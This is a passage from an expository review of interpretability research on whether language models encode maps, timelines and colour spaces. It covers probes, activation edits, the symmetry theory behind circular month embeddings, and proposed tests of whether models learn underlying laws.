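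The failure on latitude is harder to excuse. On the same sphere, one coordinate is the height above the plane of the equator, which rises steadily with latitude on every continent. A probe fitted without Europe should therefore place European cities within a few degrees of their true latitude, but Llama-2-7B's median error for Europe was 34 degrees. The model doesn't seem to have a single north–south direction that a linear probe can learn from the other four continents and apply to Europe.

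Death years are decoded more accurately for a missing period between known ones than for a missing period at either end. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. For the three middle periods, Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years, not much worse than the 101 years with no period left out. The error was 337 years for people who died after 1814 and 509 years for those who died by 1150. Word vectors had larger errors but showed the same pattern, so success in the middle periods isn't evidence of anything beyond associations.

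Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit in commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting line. This put US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in nearly the right order. On several years of newspaper articles, the method ordered days that fell between its examples but not days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues think it detects gradual changes in subject matter rather than a universal direction for time.

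They also suggest that the models may represent longitude as a circle, because cities from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan came out in nearly the right order across the Pacific. But the texts included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the models could have got much of this order from the country names.

### Changing the answer by changing the activations

None of these comparisons covers experiments that alter a model's activations and check its answers. Barenholtz explicitly excludes such evidence from the conclusion because static embeddings don't produce answers.

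Gurnee and Tegmark ran a few small experiments on individual neurons in Llama-2-7B. One neuron's activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. They also switched off a neuron that tracked location. The ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate topics, such as tropical monsoons. The model may use latitude to predict climate, or the neuron may respond to tropical weather, which would also make it correlate with latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that such neurons belong to a larger causal model of the world.

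Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited activations along whole directions instead of editing single neurons. When they pushed the activations for "Karl Popper" along a birth-year direction, Llama-2-13B changed its answer from 1902, the correct year, to 1929, 1957 and then 1968. Across 100 people, the size of the edit and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84. For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55.

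Decoding accuracy was a poor guide to how well edits changed the model's answers. Elevation was the hardest of the six tested quantities to decode, with an R² of 0.43, but edits to it had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's answers. Longitude was much easier to decode, but the model's answers about it were much harder to change.

The edits also affected quantities that Heinzerling and Inui weren't trying to change. The average correlation was 0.85 for the intended quantity and 0.58 for others. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since people born later also die later. But the directions may partly represent large and small numbers in general. An edit to the population of Zittau, a German town, changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion.

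How researchers fit a probe also affects whether it finds a direction the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted several probes for birth year to Llama-2-7B's activations for 8,000 people. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. Without the edit, the two typically differed by 3.7 decades.

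An ordinary least-squares probe explained about 93 per cent of the variance in the data it was fitted to, but edits along its direction had almost no effect. Edits using a probe with a penalty on large weights, with the size of the penalty chosen for its effect on the model's answers, reduced the difference to 2.7 decades. A direction trained only to change the answers reduced the difference to 2.5 decades, although it explained just 31 per cent of the variance in birth years. Gurnee and Tegmark also used a penalty in their probes, but they chose its size for decoding accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether their directions affect the model.

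Some models also use dates to make comparisons. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, had Llama-3-8B answer questions like whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. Editing the model's internal representation of the second person along a birth-year direction changed the answers more often than random edits did. The team counted any changed answer, whether or not it was the change the edit implied. Similar edits worked on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For questions about which of two places has the higher latitude, the edits to Llama-3-8B did little better than random ones, but the model got only 56 per cent of those questions right without edits.

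*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a small set of directions in OLMo2-7B represents the year and affects the tense of the verb that follows a phrase like "In 1850, there". Modell also steered Llama-2-7B towards chosen release years, with some success, but didn't try to steer its representation of places.

The causal evidence is therefore better for dates than for places. When Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas changed the position encoded in the taxi network, the network produced the turn that was correct from the new position. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent experiment on a general language model.

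### Newer models and a test that word averages must fail

Most of this work uses models with 13 billion weights or fewer, many of them from 2023. Barenholtz notes that larger models might order places better within countries or handle a missing continent better, and stresses that the results don't show that language models lack world models.

Tests on newer models suggest that they still know little about locations within a city, the scale at which Llama-2 was also weakest. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles or London from their coordinates, then compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B did worse than a description picked at random from other listings, and Google's Gemma-4-12B did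 only slightly better. However, the scores depend on similar wording, which may favor the random descriptions because they were also written for Airbnb.

Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on some parts of each city. Models that received coordinates as text best recalled descriptions of places from training. In parts of a city missing from training, models did better if they received locations in a form that gives nearby places similar numbers. Accurate recall of places is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what lies between them.

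Barenholtz recommends distinguishing a map from word associations with tests in which the described location differs from the one associated with the words. A stricter test would keep the words the same and change only their order. "The village lies 300 km north of Santiago" and "Santiago lies 300 km north of the village" contain the same words, so their average word vectors are identical. A model that places the village on a map should put it more than five degrees further north for the first sentence than for the second.

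## Colour, calendar and direction in the statistics of text

Researchers can check what a model encodes about places against an atlas, about dates against a calendar, and about colour against measurements of human vision. CIELAB is a colour space whose three coordinates are lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look to people, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

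### Colour words in models that can't see

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with the vectors for colour words in three early language models, including Google's BERT. They took the colour words from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names.

In one test, they fitted a linear map from the vectors to the samples' CIELAB coordinates. They scored the fit by the share of variance it explained beyond what the same map achieved on shuffled coordinates. The best model scored 0.78, and simple counts of which words occur near each colour name scored 0.70 to 0.72.

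These scores are high partly because the team made each sample's vector by averaging the vectors of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people used each name. If 30 people called a sample "blue" and 21 called it "turquoise", the average already places the sample between the two. A linear map should therefore recover much of the colour space even with 18 random vectors. Country labels inflate the scores for places in a similar way.

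The team's other test avoids this by directly checking whether pairs of names with similar vectors also have similar colours. BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 when the names appeared in sentences like "the skirt is red", so the vectors and CIELAB matched on which of two pairs was more alike roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The static word embedding fastText reached 0.23. Text therefore contains some of the layout of colours, but on this test BERT's vectors captured hardly any more of it than fastText's did.

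Abdou and colleagues also found worse alignment for colour names that often occur in fixed phrases. This makes sense, since a phrase like "red tape" contains no information about how red looks.

Researchers can also ask a model for judgements instead of reading its activations. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports that similarity ratings from GPT models reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that describes how people hear pitch. The human ratings for pitch were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

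### From "red" to "mysterious skyscape"

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colour names that visitors to a website had made up. The names' vectors aligned poorly with the colours, and alignment was even lower for subjective and abstract names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that models may need grounding to handle such names.

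But the experiment has no human baseline, and sighted people might also struggle to guess which colour someone called "mysterious skyscape". The automatic subjectivity score is also crude, since "mathematically perfect purple" gets the highest possible value even though the colour is obvious.

The same models did surprisingly well at comparing colours, such as when filling the gap in "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper". Their scores hardly depended on how subjective the colour names were. A model gets 1 point if its first choice is the right word and half a point if its second choice is. If "darker" and "lighter" were each right half of the time, a model that always made these two words its top two choices would average 0.75 without comparing the colours. On a sample of yellow shades, the models' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

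*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, October 2026) extended the same researchers' work to descriptions in several languages, testing six models with up to 9 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of similarity, the models' agreement with CIELAB was between 0 and 0.2, while agreement between different languages' descriptions of the same colours was between 0.15 and 0.7. The team concludes that the models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language rather than a geometry of colour perception.

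Agreement with CIELAB was highest in the first few layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last one. In some models it peaked before the first layer, where the representation is just an average of word vectors. Agreement also peaked much higher for English descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red" (0.31 to 0.41), than for others, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10).

The gap between the two kinds of agreement may be smaller than it looks, because small samples raise this measure. The team had 4,677 English descriptions to compare with CIELAB, but only a few hundred in most of the other languages. A model can also have information about colour despite low overall agreement, because the measure uses all of the model's activations at once and could miss a clear layout in a few dimensions. A linear probe on Mistral-7B distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7 per cent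 accuracy.

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that sensory cues in the prompt can bring a text-only model's representations closer to those of models trained on sensory data.

### Compass points in a grid

These colour studies mostly relied on researchers to connect a model's vectors to colours. Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could make this kind of connection itself from a few examples in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They wrote small grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position determined the label, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt showed labelled grids from one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast. The model then had to label grids from another part, such as south and west.

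A model might have memorised similar grids from the internet, so the team also rotated the direction labels. If someone points east and tells a lost hiker that it is north, the hiker will conclude that west is south. A model that knows how the directions relate should adapt in the same way. As a further control, the team assigned the labels at random, which destroys these relations. They ran equivalent tests on words like "left" and "top" and on colour names, with each colour given as three numbers for red, green and blue.

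The largest model, GPT-3, had the following accuracy on words that the prompt had left out:

| Words | Original | Rotated | Random labels | Guessing a word of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 was usually wrong, but rotation made almost no difference, so it wasn't just repeating memorised grids. It also probably didn't beat guessing just by choosing a direction that the prompt hadn't used, because that should work equally well with random labels, where it scored only 8 per cent. More likely, GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to each other and could sometimes fit this structure to a new grid. The four smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions.

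GPT-3 dates from 2020, and larger models have since done harder spatial tasks. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 and others on navigation problems and found that performance varied a lot with the structure of the space.

### Why the months form a circle

Word associations alone can support a rough map or timeline. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why these associations produce such regular shapes. Its theory starts with word embeddings, which depend only on how often each pair of words occurs close together.

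For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur together, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. The theory uses the quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M_ij is zero if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Training gives each word a vector so that the dot product of the vectors for words i and j (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is close to M_ij.

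The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that M turns into a multiple of itself, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives each word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue.

Now suppose that M depends only on the interval between two words. The four seasons are a small example, here with invented numbers:

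| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. These lists are the cosine and sine of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Used as coordinates before scaling, they place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are evenly spaced points on a circle.

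The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The first gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The second raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Its eigenvalue is only 0.3, so the bend is smaller than the circle. If opposite seasons occurred together more often than neighbouring ones, the bend would have the larger eigenvalue. The symmetry produces the waves, but the circle is larger than the bend only because words that are closer in time occur together more often.

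The same argument works for twelve months. Let C(d) be the entry for two months that are d months apart, and try the list cos(θi), where i is the number of the month and θ is 30 degrees or a whole multiple of it. In row i, the months d later and d earlier together contribute

C(d) [cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d))] = 2 C(d) cos(θd) × cos(θi)

Everything before the multiplication sign is the same in every row, so adding up all the intervals gives a constant times the original list. (Intervals of zero and six months occur only once per row, but they also give a constant times cos(θi).) The same is true of the sine. With θ at 30 degrees, the cosine and sine lists together trace one circle per year.

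Karkada and colleagues found nearly this pattern in English Wikipedia, and the vectors they computed from it put the months on a circle. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, had a similar circle, and the distortion of "May" shrank through its layers when the prompt made clear that the word meant the month.

The theory predicts an open curve for years, which don't repeat, and waves that vary slowly across the map for places. A linear probe can add such waves together to approximate a straight line, which would explain why researchers can decode latitudes and dates so easily. The proofs apply only to word embeddings. The evidence for language models is that their activations have similar shapes.

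### Erasing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. They describe the test as removing all such sentences, but in practice they set M to zero in the table for every pair of months and left the entries for all other words unchanged. This removes somewhat less than deleting the sentences would, because deletion would also remove some of the links between months and other words.

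With 1,000 coordinates per word, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly reproduced the erased entries.

The information about the order of the months came from other words whose use varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". When the team computed vectors from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, they still recovered the order of the months. They could not recover it with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

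This explanation depends on compression. The vocabulary has 25,000 words, so vectors with 25,000 coordinates could reproduce every entry, including the zeros. Vectors with only 1,000 coordinates must mainly capture patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. This supports the idea that compression can lead a model to store an underlying variable instead of separate facts about pairs.

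### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging words that leaves the table M unchanged, such as moving every month forward by two.

One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same interval hardly changes how often they occur near each other, and neither does a reflection that swaps major and minor. A co-occurrence table with exactly these symmetries accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in the actual table. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. In the chorales, these circles follow the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys relate. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where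 1 means the same direction.

In the other new example, *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts like "the closest constellation to Orion is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They reduced the activations to the eight directions with the most variation and fitted a linear map to positions on the celestial sphere. For objects left out of the fitting, the typical error at the best layer was 12 to 21 degrees in six of the models, which is about the radius of a constellation.

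Most of the layout must come from the model, because a linear map with only eight inputs can't give each of the 88 constellations its own arbitrary position. Constellation labels could still explain some of this accuracy, just as country labels could for places.

It is less clear what the models use the sphere for. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a much poorer sphere, yet it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree when asked for their coordinates. The sphere also almost disappeared from the main directions when the prompts were about other topics, such as an object's age. The sphere may only reflect which neighbours the model is about to name, since objects close together in the sky share many neighbours.

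Storan and colleagues show that such a sphere should appear if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects. The theory also predicts finer wave patterns on the sphere, and they found these in the expected order in five of the seven models.

They then looked for the sphere in text. Vectors built from four stargazing guides (131,000 words in total) had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. However, the team had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics already matched the sky. A Wikipedia extract 130 times as large showed almost no match, probably because many of the names have other meanings (Phoenix is also a city). The result shows that the sphere can be recovered from some text, but not that the models learned it from such text.

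### The world behind the statistics

The circle of months summarises correlations in text, and those correlations exist because the seasons affect what people do and write about. The dispute about language models often contrasts correlations in text with a model of whatever produced the text, but this distinction mostly does not apply to the months.

Karkada and colleagues make this precise by assuming that each word has a time of year when people use it most. How often two words occur together then depends only on the interval between their peaks, and this symmetry produces the circle. A real-world variable such as the time of year can therefore shape a model's vectors even if the model has processed only text.

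The vectors reflect the text even where it differs from the world. The curve formed by the word embeddings for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. The link between "ski" and "December" likewise reflects winter in the northern hemisphere. The variable behind the text also doesn't have to be physical. Bach's chords, for example, form circles because of how he composed.

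Karkada and colleagues call the colour wheels found in language models a form of perceptual grounding, while Loyola and colleagues find only weak agreement with perception. Both could be right if a model represents hue as a circle in a few dimensions and has mostly linguistic associations in the rest.

A regular shape also doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. There is some evidence that models do this for the calendar. Berdnikov and Liokumovich cite work by Engels and colleagues in which language models answered questions like "what day is 5 days after Friday?" by rotating a circle of weekdays. Rotation is enough to get from one weekday to another. Predicting an orbit takes more, because a map of positions doesn't determine how a planet moves.

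Researchers could train a model on text about an invented calendar to test whether it keeps the calendar separate from word associations. Suppose two festivals are six months apart but writers nearly always mention them together. The theory predicts that the vectors for their months will be closer than the dates justify. If the model still gave the correct interval between the festivals, it would have to be using something other than the distance between those vectors.

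## Which tests of law-learning carry over to language models

An invented calendar would have an exact answer key, because whoever invents it knows when every festival falls. Each of the six criteria for having learned a law needs a key of some kind, and for language models a tester often has to find a substitute:

| Criterion | Key it needs | Substitute for a language model | Does the test keep its force? |
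|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | The next item in new data | New text | Yes, but it proves little |
| Extrapolation | A known training range | A fine-tuning set with a deliberate gap | Only for what the fine-tuning taught |
| Decodable state | The true state | Coordinates, dates, grammatical number | Only against baselines |
| Causal use | The true state and its effect on the output | The same variables, if the right new answer is known | Mostly, in the contexts tested |
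| One law | A known formula | An invented function, or a constraint on all the answers | Partly |
| Quick adaptation | A complete state | A small world defined in the prompt, or a postulated state | More for successes than for failures |

### Prediction inside and outside the training range

Held-out prediction carries over most easily, since any new text contains its own answers. As with orbits, it proves little.

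Success at a task can be just as uninformative. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied systems that control simulated machines with the help of an internal model that predicts the effects of their actions. In one such system, TD-MPC2, they compared success with the internal model's accuracy across 30 tasks and found almost no correlation (−0.11). They also had image-trained versions of TD-MPC2 plan with the internal model alone, without the parts that had learned which actions work well. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three machines.

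It is also harder to test a model on unseen data when the data is text. A simulator can produce an orbit that is certainly not in the network's training data, but a new web page may repeat an old one that is.

Testing extrapolation requires knowing the training range. In the orbit data, stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, so a tester could try a star of ten solar masses. Nobody can say what range of distances or speeds a large collection of web text covers. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model something new and leaving out some cases to test later.

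Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and hidden ones, which had codenames such as "City 50337" for Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The model's average error was 283 km for new cities in that range and larger for closer cities. Yet it beat the baseline on questions about which country the hidden city was in, even though the fine-tuning data included no such questions. The team thinks the model had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training data. If so, a language model can fail an extrapolation test even though it has inferred the right underlying state.

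### Finding a state and changing it

The obvious baseline for a decoding test on orbits is the same probe applied to the raw coordinates. For text, the closest equivalent is a probe on static word embeddings, which record only word associations. Barenholtz found that these embeddings can capture much more than geography. They distinguished sentences about pain from similar control sentences, ranking a random pain sentence above a random control 85% to 88% of the time. They did about as well at identifying twelve emotions in stories that didn't name the emotion.

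The number of inputs matters too, because a probe with more inputs tends to score higher. The language models that Barenholtz tested supply 2,000 to 4,000 numbers per name and the embeddings only 300, so Barenholtz also compared them after reducing each to 300.

Causal tests carry over better, provided the tester knows what the edited model should answer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes the best case, in which transformers are trained on sequences from interacting agents and researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe about each agent. The researchers replaced the beliefs inside a transformer with those from a different sequence. Its predictions then fit that sequence almost as well as an unedited transformer's predictions fit the sequence it was given.

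Grammar similarly provides known answers for testing language models, because a singular subject needs a singular verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses an experiment on an older type of language model that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. Researchers corrected the model's internal record of whether the subject was singular or plural, and its accuracy improved. This improvement is better evidence that the model uses the record than a drop in accuracy would be, since almost any damage to a model can make it less accurate.

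*More than Correlation* (2023) proposes an equivalent test for places, which is to overwrite the location encoded for Tokyo with that of Buenos Aires and see whether the predicted country changes to Argentina. But a separate classifier attached to the model's last layer makes the prediction, so even a clear success wouldn't show that the model's own answers depend on the location.

Language models also work in far more varied contexts than an Othello network does. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an edit that shifted a model's answers about chakras one way with an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation. A causal result for a language model may therefore hold only in contexts like the ones tested.

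### One formula or one map

Researchers could use symbolic regression to look for Newton's law in the orbit transformer's answers because they knew the formula. Few subjects have a formula like this, but researchers can train a model on data generated from one. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, including one that divides by three and rounds down. The model could then write out definitions and work backwards from outputs to inputs, although it failed to learn some of the functions. A tester could use this set-up to check whether a model's stated definition fits its answers.

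Correct answers may have to be consistent with each other even without a formula. Paris is about 880 km from Berlin, and Berlin is about 520 km from Warsaw, so Paris can't be more than 1,400 km from Warsaw. A model that gives the first two distances correctly but puts Paris 1,800 km from Warsaw can't have taken all three distances from the same map.

*Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) uses this idea on a larger scale. The researchers ask a model for the distance between every pair of cities, find the layout that best fits the answers, and use it to predict the location of a city whose coordinates they withheld. As a baseline, they replace the distances with counts of how often the cities' names appear together.

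Large inconsistencies are evidence that no single map produced the answers. Consistency is weaker evidence that one did, because a model that had memorised every distance separately would also be consistent. The test is therefore most useful for pairs of small towns whose distance apart probably doesn't appear in any text.

### Small worlds inside a prompt

A test of quick adaptation needs a complete state, which a tester can provide by inventing a small world. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and wrote prompts in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. As the prompts grew longer, the models' activations for the words took on the layout of the grid.

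The team then gave the models examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. The open models they tested mostly did badly, with a best accuracy of about 40 per cent, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got over 75 per cent, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The models had encoded the grid but mostly failed to use it for the new task. Leading commercial models that reason in writing did better, but not reliably.

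The failure depended partly on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with a different arrangement of words. This improved the predictions of nine models from seven families. In the three models examined most closely, probes recovered the grid about equally well with and without the solved problems. But erasing the grid from the activations did more harm when the prompt included solved problems, even after accounting for the effect of erasing random directions. The solved problems seem to have helped the models use a grid they already encoded.

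### An inductive bias probe for cities

Nobody seems to have run the full inductive bias probe on a language model. Vafa and colleagues tried only a small prompting experiment, because they couldn't fine-tune commercial models and the probe's many datasets would have been expensive. An open model would remove the first obstacle. The design below is only an illustration of how the probe could work for geography.

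The state of a city is its position on the globe. For each task, the tester picks a random point on the globe and gives every city a number that falls smoothly with distance from that point. The number is 1 at the point, 0 a quarter of the way round the world and −1 on the opposite side. It is a weighted sum of the city's x, y and z coordinates on a sphere, so it has no jump where longitude changes from 180 to −180 degrees. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the names and numbers of a few cities, without explaining the numbers, then collects its predictions for other cities. The tester repeats this for, say, 100 random points.

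Suppose the point is on the equator at 150° W, in the Pacific. The labelled cities are Los Angeles (0.70), New York (0.18), Toronto (0.24) and Santiago de Cuba (0.26). A predictor that knows the cities' coordinates can solve for the three weights and get every other city right. A predictor that knows only the country gives each city the average of the labelled cities in its country:

| City | Correct number | Prediction from country alone |
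|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Vancouver | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Miami | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Havana | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Overall accuracy would be a poor score because, with enough labels, country alone accounts for most of the worldwide variation in coordinates. Comparing pairs of cities is more informative. Seattle is about 195 km from Vancouver, which is in another country, and about 4,400 km from Miami, which is in the same country. Over many random points, the correct numbers typically differ by about 0.39 between Seattle and Miami and by about 0.02 between Seattle and Vancouver. The country-only predictor always gives Seattle and Miami the same number.

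The tester would also need tasks that give each country one random number. If a model couldn't learn even these, that would be evidence of a problem with the fine-tuning. Running the original tasks on static embeddings would show how well word associations alone predict the answers.

The main possible outcomes are:

- *The model's differences match the coordinates.* It generalises by position, even within countries. If static embeddings do much worse, this would be strong evidence that the model has a map it can use for new questions. It wouldn't show that the model knows any law.
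- *They match the country-only predictor.* The model groups cities by country when it learns something new, though it may still encode finer positions.
- *They fall in between.* The model may group cities by state or region. A predictor that knows only the region would test this.
- *They match neither.* If the model passes the country tasks, it may be grouping cities by something else, such as size or language.

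The second outcome would be weak evidence against a map, because a model can have a good map and fail to use it during fine-tuning. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, showed this with small transformers trained on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks were given only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the tasks, but a recognisable world map appeared in the activations of a network trained on all seven.

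Park then fine-tuned this network on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park also fitted a probe to 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances than when it hadn't. A network trained with Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location of Atlantis didn't cause the errors.

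Park taught a network new cities, while the geography probe would teach a model new tasks about familiar cities, so Park's result may not recur. But the probe's tasks also depend on distance, and a careful tester would include some that don't.

### When the tester has the wrong state

A model can also fail a test because the tester is looking for a quantity the model doesn't use. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a network has learned that y is some fixed multiple of x. Given that y = 6 when x = 2, it has to find y when x = 4. It could calculate the multiple, 6/2 = 3, and then 3 × 4 = 12. Or it could calculate that x has doubled and double y, which also gives 12. A probe for the multiple might find nothing in a network that uses the second method, even though its answers are always right.

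Probes can also find a method that the network doesn't use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring and considered three ways of calculating the next step. Probes found the quantities needed for all three, with best R² scores of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. When the team replaced activations with ones reconstructed from each method's quantities, the method with the highest probe score did best, by about a factor of ten. This method uses a small table of numbers (a matrix exponential) to calculate the next position and velocity directly from the current ones. The team then built artificial activations from this table alone, and probes for the other two methods still scored close to their original values. The results were much weaker for a spring with friction.

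In these experiments the researchers knew every variable that affects the motion. Liu and colleagues could look for an ellipse when the force was hard to find, because both are known descriptions of the same orbit. A city's coordinates, however, leave out much that can matter in a task. Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany face each other across the Rhine, so a learner that uses only coordinates would give them nearly the same number in every task. But for many questions about the two towns, such as which language the schools use, the border matters more than the distance. A model that has seen only four labels could reasonably use the border in its predictions here too. It would then do badly on the probe, even though it might have a map along with much else that the tester left out of the state.

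Vafa and colleagues call for methods that work out a model's implicit states automatically. Until such methods exist, testers can compare several candidate states, as Vafa's team did with boards and legal moves in Othello. For cities, the candidates might include country, region, language and population. In a domain without a known set of states, such as a divorce negotiation, a failed probe would be very weak evidence about whether the model understands the negotiation. A successful probe would be more informative, as long as the tester had ruled out simpler features of the text that lead to the same answers.

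## What failure on simple physics shows about language models

Vafa's orbit transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but failed to apply the law of gravity. Some people take this as a reason to stop treating language models' fluent text as a sign of understanding. Others see it as a lesson about how to train networks, or think that a small network trained on coordinates is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

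### Prediction as evidence of understanding

The study's main experiments didn't involve a language model, but some commentators draw conclusions about language models that the experiments don't support. Van Allen, for example, argues in *Lack of world modeling means LLMs will not get to AGI* that the study shows the AI industry is not about to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling up language models.

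A more defensible argument is that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned how its world works. Ilya Sutskever, as quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, infers from how well language models predict text that they learn a world model. The orbit transformer is a counterexample to the general principle behind this inference, because it predicted a very simple world with one exact law but couldn't use that law in new tasks. Fluent text therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model has learned a world model.

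A single counterexample can refute a general principle, so the argument holds even if the orbit transformer doesn't resemble a language model. It removes one reason for thinking that language models have world models, but it doesn't imply that they lack them.

The orbit team's statements mostly fit this interpretation. Vafa (2025) summarised the idea on X: "Predictions apply to one task. World models generalize to many." Ashesh Rambachan, another team member, made a similar point about their earlier study of Manhattan routes. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world*, he says people often see models do impressive things and assume the models must have understood something about the world.

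Sutskever's defenders can reply with a narrower claim, that perhaps a network needs the underlying laws only when its data are too varied for any simpler method. Sutskever was talking about predicting "lots of different texts", while every orbit in Vafa's data was an ellipse. A network could predict all of those orbits with one geometric method, which would be useless for the cannonballs, pendulums and tides that a large collection of text also describes. The orbit experiment therefore doesn't test the narrower claim.

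### Marcus's evidence from games

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies on failures by language models themselves. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, published in June 2025, shortly before the orbit study, he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. He considers an ant to have one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can return directly to its nest.

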